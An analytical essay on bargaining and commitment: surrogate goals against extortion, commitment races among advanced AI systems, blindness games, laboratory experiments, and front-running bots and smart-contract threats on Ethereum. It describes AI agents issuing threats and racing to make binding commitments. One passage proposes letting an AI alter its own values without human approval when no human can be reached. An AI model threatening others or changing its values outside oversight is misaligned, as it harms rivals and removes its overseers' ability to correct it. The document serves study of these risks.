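| Average saving to the threatener | Threats deflected | Bargaining loss to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

Baumann concludes that a target cannot deflect nearly all threats and also keep its bargaining loss close to zero. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm the threats would do. Suppose one unit in the table equals 3 in the extortion game, where refused threats reduce the target's payoff by 30 on average. A surrogate threat that is easier for the threatener by two units would spare the principal about 28 of this loss, but the principal would lose about 3 in bargaining power. A target facing much milder threats may have no surrogate goal worth adopting.

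### Threats that still reach the original goal

Even if Alice's costs are public and exactly equal, she has no reason to switch to the surrogate threat. Oesterheld and colleagues note that Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to original threats. If it complied with 69 percent of these and 70 percent of surrogate threats, an extortionist would gain 24.5 from an original threat and 25 from a surrogate one. However, some extortionists may ignore the surrogate goal out of incompetence, and Bob's agent would then refuse their original threats more often than he wanted. With a one-percentage-point difference, his average loss from such a threat would rise only from 58 to 58.6.

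DiGiovanni describes a similar adjustment in terms of cost. The agent responds to a surrogate threat as it would to an original threat that cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. With α just above 1, the threatener does slightly better by making the surrogate threat. A larger α can compensate a threatener who isn't sure that the agent will treat surrogate and original threats alike.

A threatener might also combine the two threats to make refusal as frightening as possible, so Baumann suggests an unbounded surrogate goal. If the agent minds larger spheres more, a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can threaten to make a larger sphere instead of adding a death threat. Shared goals are harder to protect. A threat to kill someone may still be more effective than a threat to make a sphere, because it also puts pressure on her family, who don't care about spheres. To prevent this,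 her relatives would all need to adopt matching surrogate goals, and Baumann sees no obvious way for many agents to coordinate on this.

Another difficulty is that observers often infer an agent's values from its behavior. An agent that constantly avoids danger clearly wants to survive, but a well-designed surrogate goal almost never affects behavior, so outsiders see little evidence of it. One remedy in Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* is for the agent to spend some resources visibly pursuing the goal, but this is wasteful. He would prefer AI systems whose goals anyone could inspect directly.

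### Higher demands and more frequent threats

Once Bob's agent has a surrogate goal, Bob would like it to refuse every surrogate threat, since refusing costs him nothing and paying costs him 40. Alice can work this out, so if she thinks Bob can still influence the agent, she will expect it to refuse and will threaten his business instead. Bob therefore has to give up control over how the agent responds. If the agent is a human negotiator, Bob could sign a contract that cuts the negotiator's pay whenever Alice burns money, which would give the negotiator a reason to ignore Bob if he later asks them to refuse.

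Principals can also undermine the arrangement before it begins. In the desert example, a parliament that knows there will be no armies gains 1 from a demand whatever the other country does, so it would like to appoint an unusually aggressive commission. If the other parliament then declined to sign, that commission would have an army, and war would be more likely than if nobody had thought of the arrangement. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

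DiGiovanni replies that others will take part only if doing so doesn't lead to higher demands, and he offers two ways to define this condition. An agent has *participation independence* if it demands what it would have demanded had the other side declined to take part. It has *foreknowledge independence* if it demands what it would have demanded had it known in advance that the other side would decline. For example, an agent might demand 60 percent of a disputed resource whether or not the other side takes part, when it would have demanded only 50 percent had it known there would be no safe fallback. That agent satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni considers it an open question which of the two is necessary.

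A badly chosen surrogate goal can also attract threats that nobody would otherwise make. In the extortion game, a target that complies 10 percent of the time is not worth threatening. But if the extortionist lost only 1 instead of 10 by carrying out the surrogate threat, he would gain 3.1 on average from threatening this target, and its principal would lose 4 instead of nothing. For the target that complies 70 percent of the time, the surrogate goal reduces the principal's average loss per threat from 58 to 28, so it stops being worthwhile if it makes threats more than about twice as frequent.

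### What extortionists still collect

The principal's remaining loss of 28 consists entirely of payments. Baumann accepts that surrogate goals do not stop extortionists from taking resources or gaining power as a result. He presents them as protection against the worst outcomes, which occur when a threatener carries out a threat, and recommends combining them with other defenses. He also suggests adopting the surrogate goal first. If threateners later punish the agent for a policy such as refusing to pay, they may direct that punishment, too, at the surrogate goal.

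Because a surrogate goal attracts threats, an agent that has adopted one may want to get rid of it or adopt another to protect it. Yudkowsky took this as a reason to think the idea fails. Baumann answers that the agent could also come to value keeping its new goals, although he is unsure how best to build this in. An updateless agent would not have to change its goals. If the best policy, judged in advance, is to treat threats to burn money as seriously as threats to the business, the agent follows it.

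### Adopting the goal in time

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any special effort, but he isn't certain enough to rely on it. The systems may have reasons to opt out. According to *Research*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of publications, a later post on obstacles to these agreements includes signaling aggressiveness, higher demands and the selection problem.

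Committing in the wrong order could also rule the agreements out. Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the goal stands to lose if negotiation fails, so it has a reason to moderate its demands. A principal who fixes the demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later absorb the harm, has no such reason.

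DiGiovanni gives an example of how developers could accidentally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. They might forbid the AI to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against other dangers. But if a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never make it. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult any human.

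## What happens when both sides stop listening

Agents have a reason to act early, because a surrogate goal works best if an agent adopts it before making other commitments, and an incapacity helps only if the agent has it before an extortionist commits to a threat. An agent that can't hear its rival's commitments is safe if the rival knows this and therefore doesn't commit. But the rival may stop listening too, and then neither can adjust to the other's commitments.

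### Bargaining by letter

Schelling imagined a culture in which adding "cross my heart" to an offer makes it absolutely binding. If two people there bargain face to face, and each knows the worst price the other would accept, the first to make such an offer wins. A buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house offers "$16,000, cross my heart," and the seller must take it or lose the sale.

Now suppose they bargain by post. A letter binds its writer as soon as he signs it, but the other side learns of it only when it arrives. The buyer may sign a letter offering $16,000 while the seller's letter demanding $19,000 is already on its way. Neither can then accept the other's terms, and the sale falls through, although both would have preferred any price in between to no sale. Before signing, each has to consider whether the other has already signed.

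Schelling observed that this situation may favor someone who is known to be out of reach. If the seller knows that no letter can reach the buyer, he knows that a firm letter won't stop the buyer from signing one of his own. Only the seller's restraint can then prevent a stalemate. Ignorance of local customs can have the same effect. A buyer who doesn't know what "cross my heart" means won't be deterred by it, which helps him as long as the seller knows he doesn't understand it.

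However, a buyer who knows he is out of reach also has reason to be cautious, because he can't find out whether the seller has signed. Schelling added that the buyer might gain by pretending not to realize he is cut off. The seller, worried that the buyer might then sign without hesitating, might hold back from signing.

If neither side can receive the other's threats, neither can deter the other, and both may commit themselves. Schelling saw a similar danger when negotiators commit themselves in public. Union officials may stir up their members to insist on $2 an hour so that management can see the officials cannot settle for less. If management has also staked its reputation on a lower figure, neither side can retreat. Schelling suggested that if both sides fear this, they might agree to negotiate in secret, since a negotiator cannot stake a reputation on terms outsiders will never see.

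### Looking first or committing blind

An agent gains less from refusing to listen when its rival can refuse too, as a simple game shows. Two agents have to divide 100 units. Each can look at the other's commitment before making a demand or commit blind. A blind agent demands 70, and an agent that looks accepts the remaining 30 if its rival is blind. Two agents that look split the 100 evenly, while two blind agents demand 140 between them and get nothing.

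| | Agent 2 looks | Agent 2 stays blind |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 looks | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| Agent 1 stays blind | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

If only Agent 1 can stay blind, and Agent 2 knows it, blindness raises Agent 1's payoff from 50 to 70. If both agents can stay blind, the game is a version of Chicken. Each agent wants to stay blind if the other will look, and to look if the other will stay blind.

The game also has an equilibrium in which each agent stays blind with some probability *p*. An agent that looks expects 50(1 − *p*) + 30*p*, and one that stays blind expects 70(1 − *p*). The two payoffs are equal when *p* is 0.4. The agents then clash 16 percent of the time and each expects 42, compared with the 50 each would get if neither could stay blind.

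The losses depend heavily on how much a blind agent demands. If it demands *d*, then *p* is (*d* − 50)/50.

| Blind agent's demand | Chance that each stays blind | Chance of a clash | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| 60 | 0.2 | 4% | 48 |
| 70 | 0.4 | 16% | 42 |
| 80 | 0.6 | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 0.8 | 64% | 18 |

Larger demands leave less for an agent that looks, so looking becomes less attractive and clashes become more common. If blind agents demanded only 50, blindness would do no harm.

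These figures also assume that each agent correctly estimates how often the other stays blind. Suppose blind agents demand 70 and each agent thinks the other has a 30 percent chance of staying blind. Staying blind then seems to be worth 49 and looking 44, so both stay blind and get nothing. If each thinks the chance is 50 percent, looking seems better, so both look and get 50.

### Commitment races

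Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 post *The Commitment Races problem* argues that advanced AI systems could get into this kind of contest. It concerns agents that judge every action purely by its expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and yield to credible threats themselves.

Concern for reputation usually limits this behavior. Even a purely calculating child may refuse to hand over lunch money if giving in would invite more bullying. But when the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little enough, an agent can gain a great deal by committing before its rival, so it may commit before thinking carefully about what to commit to.

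An agent that predicts its rival's commitment and adapts to it has in effect moved second, even if the rival has not yet committed, so thinking hard about a rival can be a disadvantage.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies and later discover that they define bullying differently. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

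Fairness standards can conflict. Suppose two systems are dividing 100 units, and the first has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each system 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 33 and the second about 67, so each gets two thirds of the most it could use. If each system insists on the standard that favors it, their demands add up to about 117, and each regards the other as a bully it has committed to fight.

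One objection is that capable agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that pressure to commit early may lead them to act before they are wise enough to foresee it. Another objection is that people rarely make serious threats or fight damaging battles. He answers that an AI could bind itself just by changing its code, and could more easily prove that it had done so. It might also be harder to retaliate against and care less about its reputation. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she had no way to bind herself to do it.

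Kokotajlo presents catastrophic clashes as possible rather than likely, and says he is uncertain how serious the problem is. He explains why agents might hurry, but doesn't show how often their hurried demands would be incompatible.

### Staying blind without hurrying

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that agents don't need to hurry. An agent that doesn't look at its rival's commitment before making its own loses nothing by committing later, so it can take its time to work out a sensible demand, commit to it, and then look. On this view, mutual blindness is part of the solution, provided that both sides choose moderate demands and have a way to limit the damage if those demands conflict.

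The post describes two agents dividing a pie. If each commits to taking 49 percent, there is no conflict, and they can use a backup rule to split the rest. If each commits to taking 51 percent, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent. Each then destroys another half point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51. The process settles with each side holding 47 percent.

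The extra punishment is meant to discourage greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70 percent at no risk. It would get 70 if its rival had asked for only 30, and if its rival had asked for 51, it would still get 49, the same as with any smaller excessive demand.

The same rules apply to larger demands. If both agents demand *d* percent, each gets 200 − 3*d* percent, as long as this is above zero. Two demands of 55 leave each agent with 35, and two demands of 60 leave each with 20. If both demand two thirds or more, they destroy the whole pie. The rules therefore help agents that nearly agree on what is fair, but they wouldn't help the two blind agents that each demanded 70.

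A capable agent may also struggle to stay blind. While working out what to demand, it might imagine its rival accurately enough to learn what the rival will do, and the rival could exploit this. The post's author first gave his solution a 75 percent chance of working despite this difficulty. He later realized that yielding to a thoughtless rival could still benefit an agent, so he now claims only that his rules can stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

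### Closing a channel until a commitment is ready

An agent can listen at some times and not at others. In DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, each side chooses a program that determines what to demand and what to do if talks fail. Bargaining starts once each side knows which program the other has chosen. Until then, an agent can commit to limits on its program, open or close an information channel, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities.

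The channel might be a server that both sides trust to record commitments. An agent that can't yet prove its own commitment might visibly close the channel for a while, so that its rival gains nothing by committing to a high demand in the meantime. If both sides do this, both may commit to high demands.

Conditional programs make commitments more flexible, but they don't remove this risk. DiGiovanni describes a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other side will eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. Two such programs could settle on an even split. The same program would take everything from one that yields to firm demands, and would fight one that insists on 70 percent.

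A player who looks at the other's program can face a higher demand as a result. Suppose Alice has registered her program on the server, and Bob could read it before choosing his own. Someone who looks is probably planning to adapt, so Alice can write her program to demand 70 from anyone who has looked and 50 from anyone who hasn't. Bob then gets 30 if he looks and 50 if he asks for half without looking. He might instead ask for 60 without looking, and then their demands would clash.

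Bob could instead commit, without first looking at Alice's program, to a program that reads hers and lowers its demand if the two conflict. But Alice can write a clause that demands more from programs like Bob's, so the features that make his program safe also give her a reason to exploit it.

DiGiovanni therefore does not assume that agents will reach a Nash equilibrium, and he considers dropping this assumption one of the most important starting points for a theory of AI bargaining. An agent that expects to lose by learning about its rival has a reason to avoid the information it needs to find its best reply. As in the game over 100 units, mistaken beliefs can then lead to constant clashes or to none.

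The model leaves out some things that could make agents more careful. It covers only two agents at a time, so it doesn't account for the reputation an agent might gain by repeatedly refusing to listen. It also assumes that every commitment is fully credible.

### When commitments sometimes fail

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, analyzed bargainers who commit to demands but can then back down at a cost that only they know. According to Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, the analysis shows that disagreement can occur, and that when high costs of backing down are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement.

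A commitment that is easy to abandon can still do harm, because its weakness makes it tempting to try. Suppose two agents can each try to commit to taking 70 out of 100, and each attempt holds with probability *q*. If only one holds, the split is 70 to 30. If neither holds, they share equally, and if both hold, they get nothing. When *q* is below 0.4, each agent does better by trying, whatever its rival does, so both try. Both commitments then hold with probability *q*². If *q* is 0.3, this happens 9 percent of the time, and each agent expects 45.5, less than the 50 each would get if neither tried.

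More reliable commitments can make bargaining more likely to fail. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) studied bargainers who could either wait or attempt a commitment that might not succeed. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, report that this model has a single equilibrium, in which both sides try to commit to taking the entire pie. Bargaining then fails whenever both attempts succeed, which happens in 81 percent of cases if each attempt succeeds 90 percent of the time.

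Other assumptions lead to better outcomes. Chlaß and Miettinen note that bargaining is efficient in models where everyone knows how much each side would lose by backing down. The voting rule can also matter when more than two parties bargain. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that an inefficient equilibrium always exists if everyone has to agree, but that every equilibrium is efficient if a majority is enough. This is probably because a majority can leave out a member who has committed to asking for too much, whereas under unanimity any member can block the deal.

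### Demands that are hard to see

Most real agents have partial information about each other's demands, a case Wolitzky (2022) studied in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*. For example, a country may build on a disputed island without its neighbor knowing whether the buildings are for soldiers or civilians. In the basic model, one side claims a share of something, and the other sees only a noisy signal of the claim before accepting or rejecting it.

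The responder can't accept every time, because the claimant would then demand more than the responder could tolerate. In the best equilibrium, the claimant demands the whole surplus and the responder rejects the claim whenever the signal looks too aggressive. If the noise is normally distributed, the chance of agreement is 70 percent when its variance is 0.5 and 38 percent when its variance is 1. The claimant can't solve the problem by describing the claim in words, because a greedy claimant would describe it the same way.

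Wolitzky then lets the two sides take turns making claims. In the equilibria he compares, each side does better the more clearly its rival sees its claims and the less clearly it sees its rival's. He suggests that a firm with skilled lawyers and a busy chief executive might benefit because it can send clear contracts while paying little attention to counteroffers. This supports Schelling's view that being hard to reach can be an advantage.

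But the joint loss can be large. When both sides see claims with a noise variance of 1, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10 percent, the responder accepts less than 10 percent of the time. Wolitzky's formulas imply that delay then destroys about half the total value. Even then, each side would prefer to see slightly less of the other's demands.

Clearer information can also help a responder deter excessive claims. If both sides see the same signal and the game continues indefinitely, a patient responder can punish signals that look too aggressive to keep claims modest. If only the responder sees the signal, this doesn't work in the equilibria Wolitzky considers. He points out that firms and governments often hide that they have been hacked, and that publicizing such attacks could make deterrence easier.

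### People who choose not to look

Laboratory experiments are more encouraging about mutual blindness than these models are. In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) had 254 people at the University of Copenhagen bargain over 100 points in each of 15 rounds. Player A made a demand, then Player B did. If the demands added up to 100 or less, both players got what they had asked for, and otherwise they got nothing.

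In one version, Player B first chose whether to see A's demand, and A learned of this choice before making the demand. Standard theory predicts that a B player who looks will get almost nothing, because A can demand 99 points and leave B to take the last one. According to the theory, B should therefore choose not to look. At first, fewer than 40 percent of B players made this choice, but more than 85 percent did toward the end. They seem to have learned partly from experience, since they were more likely not to look if not looking had earned them more before.

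In another version, B made the same choice but A didn't learn of it, so not looking could no longer influence A's demand. On average, only 18 percent of B players chose not to look. The table gives average demands and earnings in points.

| Player B's choice | A's demand | B's demand | A's earnings | B's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not look, and A knows | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Looks, and A knows | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
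| Does not look, and A is unaware | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Looks, and A is unaware | 59.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

Visible blindness raised B's average earnings by about 15 points without lowering A's. Hidden blindness was worse for both players, because A kept asking for about 60 while B asked for about half.

When B visibly chose not to look, neither player could see the other's demand, yet they rarely clashed. Almost nine in ten players in each role demanded exactly 50. Together they earned 92 of the 100 points, compared with 77 when B visibly looked. Looking led to more failures because some B players deliberately asked for too much to punish a greedy demand. In a version where B always saw the demand, 70 percent of B players did this when A asked for 80.

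Chlaß and Miettinen tested what happens when both sides can bind themselves. Their 288 participants in Jena divided €12 in each of 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. One player proposed a split and the other stated the smallest share they would accept. If they didn't agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. Depending on the version, neither player, only the responder, or both could first announce a binding minimum.

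When only responders could commit, they could have insisted on €10, which would have left the proposer no better off than with no deal, but none did. When both sides could commit, they had to do so simultaneously and risked making incompatible demands. Both tended to insist on about €6, and responders demanded more than €6 less often than when they alone could commit. In the later rounds, players lost almost no money in either version with commitments, but when neither side could commit, they kept losing money through rejected offers.

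These players could also choose between two reasonable standards of fairness. Splitting the whole sum equally gives each player €6. The proposer would get €2 even without an agreement, so splitting only the gains from agreement gives the proposer €7 and the responder €5. Most settled on the equal split of the whole sum. This is some evidence against the fear that rival standards will lock both sides into conflict, although the two standards differed by only €1 for each player.

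People may also choose to stay ignorant of the situation itself. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) let pairs of participants choose whether to learn, for free, which of two games they were about to play. Each player found out whether the other had chosen to know. Participants recognized that declining to know could encourage their partner to cooperate more. This kind of ignorance carries less risk of a clash because the player can still respond to the partner's commitments.

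In these bargaining experiments, an equal split was an obvious solution, and the players could usually learn from several earlier rounds. Two AI agents dividing a market or settling a lawsuit might have neither advantage. The experiments suggest that mutual blindness is fairly safe when both sides expect the same terms, but they provide little evidence about cases where the sides expect different terms.

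### When an extortionist stops checking

Extortion differs from dividing a pie because the target isn't trying to win anything. Suppose the target can visibly become unable to hear threats. The extortionist can either check for this before committing or commit without checking. Each cell gives the extortionist's payoff first.

| | Target can hear | Target cannot hear |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionist checks first | +40, −40 | 0, 0 |
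| Extortionist commits without checking | +40, −40 | −10, −100 |

If the target can't see which approach the extortionist takes, the extortionist gains nothing by committing without checking and may lose 10. He should therefore check, and if he does, the target should make itself unable to hear. Deafness is safer here than in the game over 100 units, where each side gains by staying blind if the other looks.

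The extortionist can benefit from not checking whether the target can hear only if the target finds out before making itself deaf. A target that knows the threat will come either way would rather hear it and lose 40 than miss it and lose 100. This creates another commitment race, in which the extortionist tries to show that he won't check before the target shows that it can't hear.

A target that doesn't know which kind of extortionist it faces should choose deafness only if fewer than 40 percent of extortionists commit to a threat without checking the target first. The same threshold applies to refusal. The share who don't check could be much higher among ransomware gangs, because investigating each victim may cost them more than occasionally wasting a threat.

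## What trading bots and smart contracts show

Checking on another party costs almost nothing on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, whereas ransomware gangs may find it too expensive to investigate each victim. Anyone can read the blockchain's smart contracts, which are programs that carry out their terms automatically, and anyone can see many trades before they happen. Because real money is at stake, blockchains offer evidence about commitment that laboratory games can't. Much of this evidence shows that traders can lose money just because others can read what they have committed to do, a danger that Schelling's examples rarely involve.

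### Orders that others can read first

A trader on Ethereum, the blockchain that most of this research covers, signs an order and sends it to the network. The order usually waits in a public pool until a block producer puts it into the next block, a batch of transactions that the network carries out in sequence. While the order waits, the trader is largely committed, but the trade has not yet happened. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) points out that any computer on the network can simulate what a pending transaction will do.

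The block producer chooses which transactions to include and in what order. Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the most profit that anyone could make from this choice. Mancino and Sevim (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the subject, write it as

MEV(s₀, A) = max profit(s₀, σ), over all σ in Σ(A),

where s₀ is the current state of the blockchain, A is the set of pending transactions, and Σ(A) contains every possible ordering of every selection from A. They trace the first warning about the problem to a Reddit post of August 2014, a year before Ethereum launched.

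Suppose an automated exchange holds 1,000 coins and $100,000, and sets its prices so that the two numbers always multiply to 100 million. A user submits an order to spend $10,000 on coins. If his order went through before any others, he would get 90.9 coins at an average price of $110. Prices can move while he waits, so he sets a minimum of 82 coins.

A bot reads the order and pays to put one trade just before it and another just after it, which traders call a sandwich attack. The table excludes fees.

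| Step | Dollars | Coins | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot buys | $5,000 | 47.6 | $105.00 |
| User buys | $10,000 | 82.8 | $120.75 |
| Bot sells | $5,971 | 47.6 | $125.38 |

The bot makes $971 and the user gets 8.1 fewer coins. The bot could plan this because the order revealed both what the user would do and how bad a price he would accept. If he had insisted on at least 90 coins, the bot could have spent only $528 before his limit blocked the trade, and it would have made about $110. But a strict limit also makes the order fail more often when prices move for ordinary reasons.

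This user needs the bot to be unable to read his order. The bot makes no demand, so a policy of refusing threats wouldn't help him, and neither would being unable to receive messages.

### Bidding contests between bots

Several bots often spot the same opportunity. In Ethereum's early years, they competed for it in public by offering block producers higher and higher fees. Daian and colleagues recorded these contests for nine months from six computers around the world.

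In November 2018, somebody mistakenly offered to buy an obscure token at ten times its market price. Whoever filled the offer first would gain 0.79 ether (Ethereum's currency), or about $267. In under 14 seconds, two bots sent 85 bids to go first. The bids started at about 25 billionths of an ether per unit of computation. After five seconds one bot bid 134 billionths, which won and cost it about $5. The loser paid about $1.50, because the network also charges for failed attempts.

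Both bots kept bidding for almost nine seconds after the contest was over, and the price reached 8,856. At that price, the winner would have paid about 1 ether for a trade worth 0.79. The bid still made some sense, because the bot's previous bid would have cost it about 0.26 ether if it lost, slightly more than its net loss from winning.

A bot could also ignore its rival and raise its bid on a fixed schedule. Daian and colleagues call this blind raising and compare it with waiting for each rival bid before topping it. They prove that if a rival's bids take longer to arrive than a bot must wait between its own raises, some blind schedule beats any simple policy of topping the last bid. On a fast enough connection, a bot that watches its rival's bids can profit instead. Unlike Schelling's unreachable house buyer, the blind bot gains by saving time, whether or not its rival knows it is blind.

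Two bots that watched each other's bids could take turns raising by the smallest amount allowed, each ready to bid away all the profit if the other raised too early or by too much. Daian and colleagues show that this can be an equilibrium under conditions like Ethereum's at the time. It depends on a threat that a bot could neither make nor respond to if it ignored its rival's bids. Over time, most bots settled on raises of either 12.5 percent, the minimum in a common version of the network's software, or 15 percent. Daian and colleagues see this as movement toward cooperation, but they don't claim that the bots cooperated perfectly. Shared habits among programmers might explain part of the pattern.

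Winning bots kept a median of 65 percent of the revenue from the trades in the study, many of which nobody else contested. Daian and colleagues expected this share to fall if Ethereum stopped choosing block producers by computational race, because bots would then know in advance whose turn it was and could send that producer sealed bids. When bidders in a sealed contest all value the prize equally, each has to bid almost its full value.

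### What the bots take now

Ethereum has since made that change, and recent figures fit the prediction. *Exclusive data from EigenPhi reveals that sandwich attacks on Ethereum have waned*, TodayOnChain's summary of a Cointelegraph article, covers more than 95,000 sandwich attacks between November 2024 and October 2025. Traders lost about $60 million to these attacks. Most of this went to block builders, the specialized firms that now assemble blocks, and the attackers together kept only 5 percent, or about $3 million.

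Monthly extraction fell from nearly $10 million to about $2.5 million over the same period, even though trading grew. That is consistent with users hiding more of their orders, but the totals alone don't show the cause. These profit estimates can also be badly wrong. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a post on the forum of the MEV research company Flashbots, looked at a month in which EigenPhi listed $4.749 million in sandwich profits. Three attacks accounted for 99 percent of that, at a supposed total cost of $7.05, which suggests an accounting error or an unusual arrangement with block builders.

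A larger source of profit is the lag between prices on Ethereum's exchanges and those on ordinary centralized exchanges. Fast traders can exploit it without reading any particular user's order, so hiding orders would do little to stop them. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* estimates that 19 major traders made $233.8 million this way between August 2023 and March 2025, or about $12 million a month. Three of them made three quarters of it.

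Bots still spend large sums competing for a place in the block. Radar Digital's *Ethereum*, a report from November 2026, describes an attack that took $3.42 million from a financial smart contract in eight minutes. A bot copied the attack and withdrew $1.91 million of the total, but spent much of it bidding for priority. Block builders received $1.78 million, more than the original attacker did.

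### Hiding an order, and whom to trust

A user can avoid the public pool, where bots can see his order and sandwich it, by sending the order directly to a block builder or to a service that passes it on. A University of Illinois (2025) description of a research project on sandwich attacks lists private submission among the proposed remedies, along with different auction rules and ways of returning MEV to users. But the user then has to trust everyone who handles the order before it takes effect, since any of them could trade on it or sell it.

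Solana, another large blockchain, has no public pool like Ethereum's and sends orders straight to validators, the operators who will produce the next blocks. *Quants are paying $4,000 a month to front-run Solana trades* (Wise, 2026) reports on an investigation by Andrei Vacariu of Corvus Labs, which alleges that validators sell early access to these orders for 10 SOL (about $1,000) or more a month. If each sandwiched trade earned $971, as in the example above, a $4,000 subscription would pay for itself after five trades. Users may not know that anyone has read their orders.

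Encryption can reduce the trust a user needs. In one design, the user sends an encrypted order, and the block producer fixes its place in the sequence before a group of key holders decrypts it. If any seven of ten key holders can decrypt an order together, the user has to trust that no seven will secretly do so early. He must also trust that the order's size, sender and timing don't reveal too much.

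A simpler design, commit-reveal, needs no key holders. The trader posts a sealed order and opens it after the network has fixed its place. However, he can leave the order sealed if the price has moved against him, so he isn't committed to the trade unless he also puts up a deposit that he loses if he doesn't open it.

Other defenses leave the order readable but change who profits. The service MEV-Share returns some of the profit to the user. The default share is 90 percent of eligible MEV, but no payout is guaranteed, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Block Ordering Can Reward Searchers and Cut Swap Output*. The survey *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) notes that hiding transactions, auctioning the right to order them, and sharing the proceeds protect different parties.

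Hiding suits a trader who only wants his order carried out, but it is less useful to an agent that wants others to respond to its commitment. Schelling's house buyer had to show the seller his bet, and a program equilibrium works only if each program can read the other.

### Rigid bots and bait

Many trading bots already have the kind of incapacity that Schelling recommended. Their code searches for profitable trades and has no way to process a demand or a plea. Daian and colleagues found a public page where people had left messages for a bot that often profited from typing errors. One person asked it to "find it in your heart" to return the money, and another described being a single parent who hated their job. The bot couldn't process these messages, but its owner could read them, so threats might still work on an owner whom others could identify and reach.

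A bot that doesn't respond to threats can still accept a false offer. If it trades whenever a fixed test predicts a profit, anyone who knows the test can try to construct a trade that passes it but loses the bot money.

In April 2023, trading bots on Ethereum lost $25 million in about 12 seconds. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, prosecutors alleged that two brothers had spent months planning a bait-and-switch to trap the bots. The brothers exploited a flaw in software that most Ethereum validators used. A jury could not reach a verdict, and in November 2026 a federal judge acquitted them. She ruled that prosecutors hadn't shown that the brothers misrepresented anything, and noted that the trades did not take place on a regulated market whose rules forbade such conduct.

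The trap needed the software flaw as well as the bots' predictable behavior, so we can't tell from this case how much a rigid rule costs by itself. *Главный криптопаразит попал в ловушку* (Antipov, 2026) describes a similar case from June 2026, in which one of Ethereum's best-known sandwich bots fell into a trap someone had set and lost millions of dollars. A loss of $25 million is large for this business, about eight times what all sandwich attackers together kept in the year to October 2025.

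In principle, a bot's owner could deter extortion by publicizing that the bot ignores demands, without revealing how it chooses trades. But every completed trade on a blockchain is public, so rivals can often work out the bot's trading rule from its past trades.

### Moving first with a smart contract

Smart contracts can also make threats credible. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, describe a contract as a cut in a game tree. A player who deploys a contract removes some of his own future moves, and everybody can see which ones.

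*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives a small example. Player 2 has a coin and can give it to Player 1 or keep it. If he keeps it, Player 1 can accept this or trigger a nuclear war. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

- Player 2 gives up the coin: 1, 0
- Player 2 keeps the coin
  - Player 1 accepts this: 0, 1
  - Player 1 triggers the war: −∞, −∞

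Without a contract, Player 2 keeps the coin, because Player 1 would never start the war. If Player 1 deploys a contract that removes the option of accepting this, Player 2 must choose between a payoff of 0 and annihilation, so he hands over the coin. Player 1 now gets the whole gain instead of Player 2, without anyone carrying out the threat.

Player 2 could have protected himself by first deploying a contract that made him unable to give up the coin. Player 1 would then have gained nothing from a threat. But if Player 1 deploys first, his contract can respond to any contract Player 2 deploys, and can treat one that keeps the coin as a refusal. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach observe that deploying first is never a disadvantage, since a player can always deploy an empty contract. In practice, this would encourage a race to commit first.

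Landis and Schwartzbach use an example from nuclear deterrence to illustrate contracts that depend on other contracts. British prime ministers write secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate may deter an attack. But if an enemy could read the letters and had already committed to attack any country whose letters ordered retaliation, the prime minister would have no safe order to write.

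They call this use of contracts a Stackelberg attack, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first. In an auction, the other bidders can even support such an attack. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, consider three bidders competing for two identical items. Suppose they value an item at 60, 80 and 100. Normally the top two each pay just over 60. In the attack, the highest bidder deploys a contract that bids almost nothing if the other two commit to bidding even less, and otherwise bids as usual. If the others agree, he gets one item and they draw lots for the second.

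| | Normal auction | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder who values an item at 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Bidder who values an item at 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Bidder who values an item at 100 | 40 | 100 |
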